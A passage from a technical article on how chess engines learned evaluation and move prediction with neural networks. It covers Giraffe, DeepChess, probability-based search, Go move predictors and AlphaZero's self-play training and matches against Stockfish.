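The contributions add up to about 3.9, though the thesis gives 4.10. The example also differs slightly from the update rule, which gives the first change its full weight, 0.7⁰ = 1. The three contributions would then be 10, −10.3 and 5.9, for an error of 5.6. Setting λ = 0 would give 10, the first change alone, and λ = 1 would give 30, the whole rise from 10 to 40. The discounted error is smaller than either because the early fall subtracts more than the later, larger recovery adds.

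Lai trained the network with L1 loss, the absolute value of the error. Its slope is the same for small errors as for large ones, so an error of 3.9, 4.1 or 5.6 pushes the output up equally hard. Lai chose L1 because temporal differences include many outliers, which would have dominated the training under the more common squared error. The AdaDelta optimiser gave each weight its own learning rate, so rarely used weights can take larger steps when they are used. This helps in chess, where many patterns are rare.

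The self-play games in this procedure stop after 12 moves, so most never reach a result. A forum member asked what kept Giraffe from learning to score every position as 0. Lai replied that it took fixed scores from endgame tablebases, databases that in this case gave the exact result of every position with up to five pieces. Checkmates and stalemates could have worked too, but far fewer training positions are within 12 moves of one than of a tablebase position. Tablebases contain no human opinion, because programs compute them from the rules, but they gave Giraffe perfect judgements that it had not found through self-play.

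Lai suspected that relying on tablebases might leave the network weak in simple endings. A tester in a later thread, *New Giraffe*, found Giraffe about 80 Elo points weaker than the engine LittleThought in games that began from endgames, although it scored higher on a general test of strategy. But Giraffe played equally well with and without tablebases over 1,344 games, and Lai concluded that tablebases were probably not the cause of the weakness.

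### What Giraffe learned

To track progress, Lai used the Strategic Test Suite, which contains 1,500 positions, each worth up to 10 points depending on the move chosen. Starting with an evaluation based only on material, Giraffe scored about 6,000 out of 15,000. After three days of training, it scored about 9,500, with peaks above 9,700, and had stopped improving. Lai did not train Giraffe on any of the suite's positions but used the suite to judge when training had converged, so the final score may be slightly inflated.

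The network had learned more than piece values. In another thread, *New Giraffe (Aug 28)*, Lai listed Giraffe's scores for White with one black pawn missing from the starting position. On a scale where 100 is a certain win, the score was about 7 without the a-pawn, 13 without the c-, d- or e-pawn, 20 without the f-pawn and 18 without the g-pawn. Shannon's formula values each pawn at 1. Lai guessed that the f- and g-pawns scored highest because losing them makes it easier to attack the king.

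### Was it as good as the top engines' evaluations?

Lai compared Giraffe with other engines on the Strategic Test Suite and concluded that its evaluation had "at least comparable positional understanding" to those of the top engines. The other engines had 0.1 seconds per position, while Giraffe ran with 0.1, 0.5 and 1 second. Lai wanted to compare the quality of the evaluations, and Giraffe searched up to ten times more slowly than the best engines, so it got more time to compensate. With one second per position, Giraffe scored about 9,750, more than almost every other engine Lai tried except Stockfish.

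Giving Giraffe more time is reasonable if the aim is only to test its evaluation, but the suite doesn't measure evaluation directly. An engine earns points for the move its search selects, so the score also depends on the search. The suite's 15 themes include knight outposts, open files, control of the centre and king activity, and it avoids positions with deep tactics. Counting material was enough to score 6,000 points. Lai thought the suite might underrate Giraffe, because it tests ideas that were already coded into other engines, and their programmers may have tuned them on the suite. He also thought Giraffe had probably learned patterns that no person had studied, but gave no example.

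Later results cast more doubt on the suite as a measure of chess understanding. In *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, jomega ran newer engines on the suite and reported 84.7% for Stockfish 14 and 61.8% for Leela. Giraffe's 9,500 points come to 63%, slightly more than Leela's score, though Leela is a far stronger engine. jomega's test allowed less than a tenth of a second per position, which probably lowered Leela's score because it evaluates positions slowly. Even with 3 seconds, Stockfish chose a different move from the suite's best move in 220 of the 1,500 positions, and some of the suite's choices may be wrong.

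A forum member, Kai Laskos, made a more direct comparison a few days before Lai released the thesis. He matched Giraffe against Fruit, the older engine with the rather simple evaluation, and limited both to one ply plus quiescence search, so that speed hardly mattered. Fruit won 59 to 41. At 40 moves in 30 seconds, where Giraffe's slower search put it at a disadvantage, Fruit won 85 to 15. The one-ply result is evidence against the idea that Giraffe's evaluation was on a par with the best, but it doesn't prove that Fruit's was better, because the match was short and engines differ in how they handle captures.

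Lai estimated that the whole program played at about the level of an International Master, a title that requires a rating of around 2400. He placed players at that level in the top 2.2% of rated tournament players. On CCRL's scale for engines, Giraffe was rated 2382 ± 42 after 189 games. Robert Hyatt, the author of Crafty, had watched Giraffe play online and was not convinced that it had reached International Master level. Another forum member ran 200 games between Giraffe and a development version of Crafty. Crafty scored 89%, which corresponds to a lead of about 350 rating points.

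Press reports applied the claim about Giraffe's evaluation to the whole program. A LessWrong post, *[LINK] Deep Learning Machine Teaches Itself Chess in 72 Hours*, quoted an MIT Technology Review article that said Giraffe played "at the same level as the best conventional chess engines". Hyatt replied that a program rated about 2300 was far below the top programs, which were rated 3400 or more, and that the article contradicted itself by also comparing Giraffe to an International Master. In the thread *New Giraffe (Sept 8)*, Lai agreed that the magazine had exaggerated the thesis's claims and said it had published the article without consulting him.

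Other outlets added errors. The Independent's *Machine teaches itself chess in 24 hours* gave the training time as three days in the article itself, and its headline claimed that nobody had told Giraffe the rules, although Lai had programmed them in. Popular Science's *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Computer Chess Beyond Brute Force* reported that only Stockfish 5 had beaten Giraffe on the test, without mentioning the extra time. In *Giraffe the little chess engine that* (2015), a MetaFilter discussion of the news, one member objected to a description of Giraffe as the first machine to play by evaluating the board, which engines had been doing since Shannon.

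### DeepChess compares two positions

Eli David, Nathan Netanyahu and Lior Wolf instead used game results to train a network to evaluate positions. Their paper, *DeepChess*, won a best-paper award at a conference in 2016. The network takes two positions and predicts which is better for White, rather than scoring each one.

DeepChess was trained on positions from CCRL's collection of 640,000 games between engines. David and colleagues discarded the draws and took ten random positions from each remaining game, which gave about 2.2 million positions from games that White won and 1.6 million from games that Black won. They skipped the first five moves and any position in which the next move was a capture, since the opponent often recaptures at once. Each training example paired a position from a White win with one from a Black win, in random order, and the network had to pick the one from the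 White win. A single label can easily be misleading, because the eventual loser may have been winning at that point, so the method relies on positions from White's wins being better for White on average.

Training had three stages:

1. **Pretraining without results.** A network learned to squeeze 773 inputs (the 768-bit bitmap, the side to move and castling rights) into 100 numbers, through layers of 600, 400 and 200. Each layer in turn learned to compress its input so that a temporary extra layer could reconstruct it. This teaches the network which arrangements of pieces commonly occur together, but nothing about who is winning.
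2. **Learning to compare.** Two copies of this network, with identical weights, processed one position each. Four further layers took both sets of 100 numbers and predicted the better position. All the weights, including those from pretraining, changed during this stage, which used a million new pairs in each of 1,000 rounds.
3. **Compression.** The full network was too slow for a search, so a much smaller one learned to copy its outputs. The small network agreed with the game results for 97.1% of pairs. A network of the same size that learned directly from the results managed 95.4%.

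The full network picked the right position in 98.0% of the pairs that David and colleagues had held back for testing. That figure looks too high. Many of the positions come from early in the game, when two well-matched engines are still about level, and nobody could name the winner so reliably from the board. The figure is probably so high because they held back individual positions rather than whole games. Almost every test position would then have come from a game that also supplied training positions, often with the same pawn structure, and the network could partly have learned to recognise games. Each position came up about 500 times in training, so the network could have overfitted to positions, although David and colleagues argued that overfitting was impossible because nearly every pair was new.

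Matches are better evidence, since they don't depend on the test pairs. To play, the network needed a search that could work without scores. Alpha-beta uses scores only to determine which position is better, not by how much, so David and colleagues replaced the number stored for each of its two bounds with a position. If the network ranks a new leaf above the position that represents the best outcome so far, the leaf takes its place. If the leaf is also better than the opponent would allow, the search abandons that branch. One weakness is that the network's rankings could be inconsistent, unlike numerical scores. It could rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

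They put the compressed network into Falcon, a strong engine that David had worked on, in place of an evaluation with more than 100 hand-tuned parameters. The result was four times slower than the original. Each match had 100 games, with 30 minutes per game for the opponent:

| Opponent | Time for DeepChess | Score | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty | 30 minutes | 59–41 | +63 |
| Falcon | 30 minutes | 51.5–48.5 | +10 |
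| Falcon | 2 hours | 63.5–36.5 | +96 |

The matches against Falcon test the evaluation function more directly than Lai's comparison did, because both programs used largely the same search. At equal time, the results were too close to show which program was stronger. When DeepChess had four times as long, which made up for its slower network, it was clearly ahead, so its evaluations were probably more accurate than those of Falcon's hand-written function. The evidence for the paper's claim of grandmaster strength is less direct, because DeepChess played no grandmasters and the claim is based on Falcon's reputation and results in computer championships.

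David and colleagues also tested the network on pairs of positions that differed in only one feature. It had learned the values of the pieces, and it rated positions higher for passed pawns, castling rights and a safe king. In some positions it rated an attack above an extra pawn or two, and it chose several sacrifices that grandmasters had played.

The DeepChess paper describes the system as learning without any prior knowledge, even of the rules. This is true of the network's inputs, which are plainer than Giraffe's, but the legal moves came from Falcon's search, which had been tuned for years. The training games also contained chess knowledge, because strong engines had played them, mostly using hand-written evaluations. A position with a safe king and active pieces therefore tended to come from a win partly because the winning engine could use those advantages. Giraffe's starting positions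 also came from engine games, but its training didn't use the results of those games.

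## Learning to predict the best move: Giraffe's second network

KnightCap and Giraffe evaluated positions slowly, so they could examine fewer than their rivals. Baxter and colleagues thought a program might make up for this by learning which lines to search, and expected far greater gains from that than from a better evaluation. Lai took up the idea in the second half of the thesis. Giraffe's second network estimates each legal move's chance of being the best one, and the search uses these estimates to decide how far to follow each line.

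### A limit on probability instead of depth

A conventional search stops each line after a set number of plies, with some adjustments. Lai replaced this depth limit with a probability limit. In theory, every position has at least one line of perfect play to the end of the game, and Lai assumes for simplicity that there is only one. Giraffe estimates the probability that each position it searches lies on that line. When the probability falls below a threshold, such as 0.0000001, Giraffe stops searching deeper and evaluates the position.

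The root has a chance of 1, and each move passes on a share of it:

P(new position) = P(current position) × P(the move is best in the current position)

The shares of all the moves in a position add up to 1. A program with no information about the moves can give each of n legal moves a share of 1/n. If every position had 35 moves, the chance would drop below Lai's threshold at the fifth ply, so the search would act like one with a five-ply depth limit. The two methods differ when some branches have far fewer moves than others. For example, a check usually leaves only a few legal replies, and an exchange of queens removes the pieces with the most moves.

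Suppose White has only two legal moves. Move A is forcing, and every position after it has two legal moves. Move B leads to open play, and every position after it has ten. If all legal moves are equally likely and the search stops once a line's probability falls below 0.01, each move starts at 0.5. After A, the probability halves at every ply and falls below the threshold at the seventh. After B, it drops to 0.05 and then to 0.005, so the search stops at the third ply.

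Suppose a network has learned to tell the moves apart. It gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8. In each position after A, it gives one move 0.7 and the other 0.3. In each position after B, it gives one move 0.55 and the other nine 0.05 each. A threshold of 0.03 keeps the number of leaves about the same as before. The counts below leave out alpha-beta pruning.

| When the search stops | Depth after A | Leaves after A | Depth after B | Leaves after B |
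|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 plies | 3 | 4 | 3 | 100 |
| Chance below 0.01, equal probabilities | 7 | 64 | 3 | 100 |
| Chance below 0.03, learned probabilities | 3 to 7 | 10 | 3 to 7 | 136 |

With a depth limit, 96% of the leaves come after B because B has more moves. Equal probabilities let the search go much deeper after A with little extra computation. Learned probabilities also let it search some moves more deeply than others within each branch. After B, it follows the favoured moves for seven plies, but 99 of the 136 leaves are only three plies deep.

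Equal probabilities can also make the search go deeper into bad lines. A player who gives away a queen for nothing has fewer moves afterwards, so the search follows that line further, although a sensible player would never choose it. A network can learn to give such moves a low probability.

In Lai's test, the equal-probability search beat the depth-limited one by 26 ± 12 Elo points, or about 53% to 47%. Lai thought this a significant gain, because the two methods search much the same tree in most positions. But Lai compared only basic versions of the two methods and had no time to test advanced ones. Many depth-limited engines already search further after a check or when there is only one legal reply, which captures some of the same benefit. Posting as matthewlai, Lai described the new algorithms as naive and almost untuned.

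### Shogi programs got there first

A program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, searched by probability 13 years before Giraffe, which Lai believed was the first engine to do so. In *Game-Tree Search Algorithm Based on Realization Probability*, Tsuruoka, Yokoyama and Chikayama (2002) also multiplied probabilities along each line and stopped at a threshold. They estimated how likely players were to make a move by sorting moves into categories and counting, in 600 professional games, how often a player chose a move from a category when one was available. Professionals chose recaptures that won material between 58% and 89% of the time, depending on the gain, and captures that lost material 2% of the time.

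Their program, Gekisashi, won 71% of its decisive games against a version of itself with a depth limit, and 55% when it had half as much time. This gain was much larger than Lai's, even though the opponent already extended its search after checks and recaptures. One likely reason is that Gekisashi's probabilities reflected knowledge about moves, while Lai's first version treated all moves alike. Shogi players can also put captured pieces back on the board, which gives them more moves to choose from, so a program gains more by neglecting the bad ones. According to Winands and Björnsson (2008), Gekisashi won the 2002 World Computer Shogi Championship, and the method became widely accepted in computer shogi.

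Tsuruoka and colleagues note that taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so the threshold becomes a fixed allowance that each move partly uses up. In base 2, Lai's threshold gives each line an allowance of about 23. A move with probability 1/2 uses 1, and a move with probability 1/35 uses about 5. The search can therefore follow a line of very likely moves for 24 plies but stops after five on a line of average ones.

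This creates a new kind of horizon effect. The search ends a line early if it contains an unlikely move, perhaps before reaching the reply that refutes that move. A program in a bad position then tends to pick unlikely moves, because its search is too shallow to find their flaws. When an unlikely move appears better than the best one so far, Gekisashi searches it again as if its probability were 0.5. Lai's simplified pseudocode doesn't include this step.

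### Training the move network

Lai replaced counts for broad categories with a neural network that judges each move in its own position. Its inputs are the 363 features that describe the position to Giraffe's evaluator, plus five facts about the move: the type of piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, any promotion, and the move's rank among the legal moves. The output is a single number between 0 and 1. Giraffe runs the network on every legal move and scales the results so that they add up to 1. (AlphaZero's policy, by contrast, covers all the moves in one forward pass.)

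The network takes a move's rank as an input because the move's chance of being best depends on the alternatives. If four other moves look clearly better, at least one of them will probably turn out well, and the fifth is hardly worth searching. If only one looks better, that judgment could easily be wrong, so the second move is worth some search time. But Giraffe needs the probabilities to rank the moves, so it runs the network twice for each move. In the first pass, it gives every move the top rank and sorts the moves by the results. In the second, it uses the ranks from the first. A typical position with 35 legal moves therefore takes 70 runs.

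Lai could not train the move network on the evaluator's training positions, because too few of them were as lopsided as those that come up in a search. Instead, Lai ran timed searches from the evaluator's positions and randomly sampled 5 million of the positions that the searches reached.

Giraffe then searched each of the 5 million positions for a limited time, using its trained evaluator and equal probabilities for all moves, and Lai labelled the move it chose as the best. Every legal move became one training example, with a target of 1 for the chosen move and 0 for the rest. The loss for an output p was −log p if the target was 1 and −log(1 − p) if it was 0. For example, an output of 0.2 had a loss of 1.61 for the chosen move but 0.22 for a rejected one.

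The network therefore learned to predict the result of a search without running one. Its labels came from Giraffe's own search, not from human moves or a stronger engine, so they included that search's mistakes. If the evaluator underrated a certain kind of attack, the search would tend not to choose moves that started one, and the network would learn to give those moves low probabilities. Searches that used the network could have supplied better labels for another round of training, but Lai describes only one round, whereas AlphaZero repeats the cycle many times.

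### Accuracy and playing strength

Lai measured how highly the network ranked the move that the search had chosen. Some of these moves are easy to predict, because they simply win material. Lai therefore also tested the network on positions in which the best move was not a winning capture:

| Rank of the best move | All positions | Without winning captures |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45.7% | 28.4% |
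| In the top three | 69.6% | 55.4% |
| In the top five | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| In the top ten | 88.8% | 85.4% |

A random order of 35 moves would put the best one first about 3% of the time and in the top three about 9%. The network did far better even in the harder positions, so it had learned more than how to take undefended pieces. Still, the best move ranked below tenth in about one position in nine, and a program that considered only the top ten would miss it. Giraffe usually searches low-ranked moves less deeply instead of skipping them.

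Lai tested the network by playing 3,000 games with and without it. It added 48 ± 12 Elo points, not counting the time it took to run. Near the leaves of the search tree, assigning probabilities could take longer than searching the positions, so Giraffe used the network only where it expected to search more than about 100 positions below the current one. This reduced the gain to about 20 ± 12 Elo points, equivalent to scoring 53% in a match.

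Running the neural networks on a faster processor might have preserved more of the gain, but Giraffe did not use graphics chips. Lai explained in the thread *New Giraffe* that sending data to one took longer than evaluating a position on the CPU. Lai had not yet adapted the move network to the new version of Giraffe discussed there, and suspected that its absence had changed the program's style of play.

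### Copying experts in Go and chess

Other researchers were training networks to predict the moves of strong human players, mostly in Go. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) used 29.4 million moves from 160,000 games on a Go server. Its largest network had 12 layers and predicted 55% of the moves in games it had not seen. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, predicted 52% on a sample of positions. The expert's move was among the network's ten highest-ranked moves 94% of the time.

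Without any search, the network won 97% of its games against GNU Go, a traditional search program. It was about even with Pachi, a stronger program, when Pachi played out 10,000 simulated games before each move. With 100,000 simulations, Pachi won 89%. The network's inputs included the rank of the player it was imitating, so Maddison and colleagues could set it to play like a weaker or stronger one. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of its games when set to the lowest expert grade and 68% when set to one of the highest.

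Barak Oshri and Nishith Khandwala tried something similar in chess for a Stanford course project in 2015. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *ConvChess* article, their program uses one convolutional network to predict which piece will move and six others, one for each type of piece, to predict where it will go. The program multiplies the two predictions and plays the legal move with the highest result.

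The first network picked the right piece 38.3% of the time. The others found the right destination for 56% of knight moves and 52% of pawn moves, but only 30% of rook moves and 27% of queen moves. If errors in choosing the piece and the destination were independent, the program would have predicted about 10% to 21% of complete moves, depending on the piece. In 100 games against the engine Sunfish, it drew 26 and lost the rest.

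Oshri and Khandwala had expected worse results than in Go because chess is more tactical, and a network that chooses moves by their resemblance to past ones cannot check for an overlooked capture. Their experiment is weak evidence for this explanation because they trained on only 245,000 moves, about 1% of what Maddison and colleagues used, and their networks were much smaller. Rooks and queens also have more squares to choose from, and three small convolutional layers may not carry information far enough across the board for these pieces.

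### Why matching the best move isn't the same as playing well

Accuracy at predicting a reference move is easy to measure, but it treats every mismatch as equally bad. A program that matches 97.5% of the reference moves but gives away its queen on the others will lose most of its games to a good opponent. Yet a program can match only half of the reference moves and be as strong as the reference, if its other moves are equally good. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, gave a similar warning about their own network. They added that its weak moves would create positions that experts never reach, and that it might play badly in them.

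Both problems appear in a test by Sabatelli and colleagues. Their network scored positions instead of predicting moves, and played the move that led to the best-scoring position. On 25 very difficult test positions, it found the recommended move only twice. According to a deep Stockfish search, one of its other moves was just as good as the recommended one, and 17 of the 25 moves were no more than 1.5 pawns worse. But six were at least four pawns worse or allowed a forced mate. The network still reached a rating of about 2000 in 30 games on a chess server, higher than its 8% agreement with the recommended moves would suggest.

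Ties also limit how well a network can score. Ruoss and colleagues labelled positions with Stockfish's best move and picked one arbitrarily when several had the same value. They counted every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in two and a mate in five were tied. A network that always chose a best move would still disagree with some of these labels. Lai's quiet positions probably contained many near-ties too, which would explain part of the drop from 45.7% to 28.4%.

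The score also depends on whose moves the network's choices are compared with. Clark and Storkey's networks predicted 44.4% of the moves in one collection of amateur games and 41.1% in a collection of professional games, but the network trained on the professional games did slightly better against GNU Go. In chess, even very strong versions of Leela match at most 46% of human moves, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020).

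A network can even predict moves by methods that don't help it play. Clark and Storkey left the previous moves out of their inputs because a network might learn to guess that the next stone would land near the last one. In other researchers' earlier work, a network's accuracy had dropped from 34.6% to 21.8% without the previous moves. Maddison and colleagues included them. One of their smaller networks predicted 48.0% of moves and beat GNU Go in 62% of games, while Clark and Storkey's network predicted 44.4% and beat it in 86%. The previous moves may partly explain why the more accurate network won less often, but the networks also differed in depth.

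Accuracy is a better guide to playing strength among similar networks. The five that Maddison and colleagues trained had accuracies of 37.5%, 48.0%, 51.2%, 54.5% and 55.2%, and their winning rates against GNU Go rose in the same order, from 3% to 97%. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec, 2017) also reports a strong correlation between accuracy and playing strength.

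Changing the training method can make puzzle scores a poor guide to playing strength. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes chess networks that were given a bonus in training for spreading their probability over more moves. One solved 94.9% of a set of puzzles, about one percentage point more than the original network, but was no stronger in games. Another, trained with a much larger bonus, still solved 83.1% of the puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original. Puzzles usually have one clearly best move, but most positions in a game do not, so a network can get worse at choosing ordinary moves while remaining good at puzzles.

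Matches avoid these problems, although they take longer. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a project that tests its networks against Stockfish, playing each opening once with each colour. The networks play some games without search and others with a short search, because a move predictor can be useful to a search without being a good player. Giraffe's move network only had to help the search. If it ranked a bad move first, the search could still find a better one, so the 20-point gain in matches is a better measure of its value than the 45.7% accuracy.

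## Training evaluation and policy together through search: AlphaZero and Leela

Giraffe's move network learned from searches that made no use of it, and its training ended after one round. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, trains its network in a cycle. The network guides a search, the search's choices and the game results train the network, and the improved network guides the next search. Silver and colleagues adapted the method from AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had learned Go entirely from games against itself, and used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go.

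### One network with two outputs

AlphaZero's network takes a position s and computes two outputs at once:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for all the network's weights. The policy p gives each move a probability, and the value v estimates the result of the game for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both outputs use the same convolutional layers, so what those layers learn about king safety, for example, can help with both.

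### The search

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers developed in 2006. The name comes from the original way of evaluating a position, which was to finish the game many times with random moves and average the results. AlphaZero uses the network's value instead. The tree starts with only the current position and grows by one position with each pass, or simulation:

1. **Select.** Start at the root and follow the move with the highest selection score, position by position, until reaching one that the network has not evaluated.
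2. **Evaluate.** Run the network on that position. Store its policy for the moves that follow, and take its value v.
3. **Back up.** Return along the path to the root, adding one visit to each move and updating its average value with v. The sign of v flips at every ply, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

As Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues set out in *Diversifying AI* (2023), the selection score of move a in position s is:

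Q(s, a) + C(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, and P is the prior, the probability that the policy gave the move. N(s) counts visits to the position, and N(s, a) counts visits to the move. C(s) sets the weight of exploration and grows slowly as the search goes on. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits.

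Suppose C is 1.5 and the search has visited a position 100 times. There are three legal moves:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.50 × 10 / 61 = 0.123 | 0.223 |
| B | 0.05 | 3 | 0.20 | 1.5 × 0.05 × 10 / 4 = 0.188 | 0.388 |
| C | 0.45 | 37 | 0.00 | 1.5 × 0.45 × 10 / 38 = 0.178 | 0.178 |

The search tries B next, although the policy gave it a low probability. If that simulation returns −0.60, B's average drops from 0.20 to 0 and its score to about 0.15, so the search goes back to A. If B's average instead stays at 0.20, B gets 20 simulations in a row before A gets another.

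Giraffe searched a move less deeply if its move network gave that move a low probability. AlphaZero's search relies most on the prior at the start, then mainly on the values as visits accumulate. A very low prior can still keep the search from trying a move for a long time. If the best move has an average value of 0.20 and C stays at 1.5, the search first tries an unvisited move with a prior of 0.001 after about 18,000 simulations.

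After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average evaluation, which may be based on only a few evaluations that happened to be too high.

### Averages instead of minimax

Alpha-beta search gives a position the value of its best line, while AlphaZero averages the evaluations of all the positions it has searched below it. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks, which sometimes make large, arbitrary errors. Alpha-beta picks out extreme scores, so one badly overrated leaf can determine the move chosen. Such errors tend to cancel out in an average over thousands of leaves.

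Averages, however, respond slowly to a refutation. If 99 simulations have found a move promising and the next finds a reply that wins for the opponent, the average barely changes. It falls only as the search sends more simulations to that reply. Monte Carlo tree search had done poorly in chess before AlphaZero, and many researchers thought alpha-beta was inherently better for the game. AlphaZero's results contradicted that view, but they didn't show that networks need averaging. Stockfish later combined a small network with alpha-beta and overtook the programs that used averaging.

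### Self-play and the loss

Training starts with random weights. AlphaZero plays both sides of each game and runs 800 simulations before each move. To avoid the near-identical games that had spoiled KnightCap's self-play, it adds noise to the priors at the root, so that the search also tries moves with low priors. Early in each game, it also picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, then switches to playing the most visited move. Zahavy and colleagues put the switch after the first 30 moves.

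Each position in a finished game becomes a training example with two targets. The value target z is the result of the game: −1, 0 or +1. The policy target π is each move's share of the visits. The network's weights change to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second, called cross-entropy, is smallest when the policy matches the visit shares. The third penalizes large weights.

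Suppose the average values in the example stay the same until the search has made 800 visits. It will then have visited B about 505 times, A 203 and C 92. The targets are therefore 0.63 for B, 0.25 for A and 0.12 for C, compared with priors of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45. The policy loss is 2.16, and would be 0.89 if the priors had matched the targets. If the network valued the position at 0.10 and the player to move went on to win, the value loss is 0.9² = 0.81. Training then raises B's probability, lowers those of A and C, and raises the network's value for the position.

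AlphaZero uses the game's final result as the training target for every position, which corresponds to λ = 1 in temporal-difference learning. A late blunder therefore counts against the good moves before it. This is tolerable because training averages over millions of games, and because both players search before they move, so serious blunders become rarer as training goes on.

### Why the search is a better teacher than the policy

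The policy improves by learning from the search, which adds information that a single forward pass lacks. Training the policy only on its own choices would not provide this information. The search applies the value output to hundreds of later positions, where a move's consequences are often clearer, and uses the rules to recognise mates and draws with certainty. Its visit counts therefore correct some of the policy's mistakes. Once the policy has learned a correction, the next search starts from the improved priors and can use its simulations to find others.

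Silver, Hubert and colleagues' full account of AlphaZero, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (*Science*, 2018), follows one search from 100 simulations to a million. AlphaZero considered advancing a pawn to c6 but eventually advanced another to d5. Zahavy and colleagues put the total benefit of search at about 1,000 Elo points over playing the policy's highest-rated move, so even a fully trained policy is far weaker than the search it guides.

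The search is not guaranteed to improve on the policy in every position. As in Giraffe, errors in the evaluation can lead the search to the wrong moves, which the policy then copies. The game results correct these errors, but only for positions that come up in self-play.

### AlphaZero and Giraffe compared

Lai joined DeepMind after writing Giraffe and co-wrote both AlphaZero papers. The *Science* paper lists Lai among the four people who implemented the program, and among those who advised on the algorithm's design and worked on the experiments. The two programs share the aim of learning chess through self-play, but they differ at almost every step:

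| | Giraffe | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Evaluator first copied a material count | Random |
| Starting positions | From computer games, with a random move added | The normal starting position |
| Inputs | 363 features, including attackers and mobility | 119 planes showing pieces, recent positions and rule-related facts |
| Networks | One for evaluation and another for moves | One with two outputs |
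| Value target | Its own later evaluations, with tablebase scores as fixed points | Final result of the game |
| Policy target | The one move a search chose | Each move's share of the visits |
| Rounds of policy training | One | Continuous |
| Search | Alpha-beta with a probability limit | Monte Carlo tree search |
| Training hardware | One 20-core computer for three days | More than 5,000 specialised chips for nine hours |

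Visit shares give the network more information to learn from than a single chosen move. If two moves are about equally good, Giraffe's method labels one as right and the other as wrong, while AlphaZero's can give each a share close to half.

Silver and colleagues didn't test these differences one by one, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them made AlphaZero so much stronger. Meep, an earlier program they describe, had already learned by self-play from random starting weights, and it won 13 of 15 games against International Masters. But it learned only the weights of hand-made features, which is a much smaller task than learning the features as well.

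Silver and colleagues still gave AlphaZero some knowledge of chess, but none about how to play well. They list the rules, an input and output format that matches the board's grid, the typical number of legal moves (used to scale the exploration noise), and a maximum game length, after which the game counted as a draw.

### The scale of training

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. It played 44 million games in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 a second, and trained on an average of about 65 positions per game. Five thousand of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, generated the games. Another 64 newer TPUs trained the network according to the 2017 paper, or 16 according to the 2018 paper.

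The game-playing chips alone ran for 45,000 chip-hours, compared with 1,440 core-hours for Giraffe, and one TPU does far more neural-network arithmetic than one processor core. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, in test games at one second per move, which is the basis for the often-repeated claim that it mastered chess in four hours. Those four hours of self-play would have taken a single chip more than two years. Silver and colleagues repeated the training and reached similar strength each time, so the result did not depend on a lucky run.

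### The matches against Stockfish

In the first match against Stockfish, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. 25 of the wins came with White. Its 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Each engine had a minute per move, in which AlphaZero could examine about 4.8 million positions, at 80,000 a second, and Stockfish about 4.2 billion, at 70 million a second.

The Chess Programming Wiki calls the result a tremendous achievement but notes criticism of the playing conditions and a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero. The *Science* paper reports a new match of 1,000 games and several extra ones, which address most of the complaints:

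| Problem with the 2017 match | What changed in 2018 |
|---|---|
| A fixed minute per move kept Stockfish from saving time for difficult decisions | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish had 64 threads but only 1 GB of memory for storing searched positions | 44 processor cores, as in the 2016 engine championship |
| Stockfish 8 was about a year old | An extra match against the development version of 13 January 2018 |
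| Stockfish had no opening book, a stored list of good early moves | An extra match against a version with a strong book |
| AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, which Stockfish could not use | Extra matches in which AlphaZero had less time |

AlphaZero won the main match, again against Stockfish 8, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. Its score of 57.5% corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, half its lead in 2017. The drop may be due to better conditions for Stockfish or to longer thinking time, which tends to produce more draws. AlphaZero also won all the extra matches, including ones that began from common human openings.

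These matches settle the objections about time control and version. The hardware is harder to judge, because there is no neutral way to equate a TPU with a set of processor cores. Silver and colleagues say that each of AlphaZero's four TPUs ran a network about as fast as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card of the time. The best evidence on this question is that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, which is like running on hardware ten times slower. With that handicap, it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did.

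DeepMind organised all these matches itself and never released the program. It published some of the games, ten from the first match and another 210 with the announcement *AlphaZero* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018). Outsiders could study AlphaZero's moves but couldn't test it under their own conditions.

### What one self-taught player misses

A program that learns only from its own games gets little practice in positions that rarely arise in them. Zahavy and colleagues, including Lai, studied puzzles that people can mostly solve but that are difficult for strong engines. Some require a long plan or a move that looks wrong, and others look nothing like the positions in self-play. One set consists of Penrose positions, named after the mathematician Roger Penrose. In the best-known one, Black is far ahead in material but can't break through a locked pawn structure.

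Zahavy and colleagues argue that chess is too large for AlphaZero to find perfect play, so it settles on one good way of playing, which may fail in an unfamiliar position. They add that people can set aside an approach that has worked before and try another. They therefore trained a team of players that each approach the game differently, and tested whether the team could solve more puzzles than one AlphaZero.

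All the players share one network, and an extra input tells it which player it is acting as. Player 0 tries only to win. The others also earn a bonus for reaching positions that set them apart from their most similar teammate:

r = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

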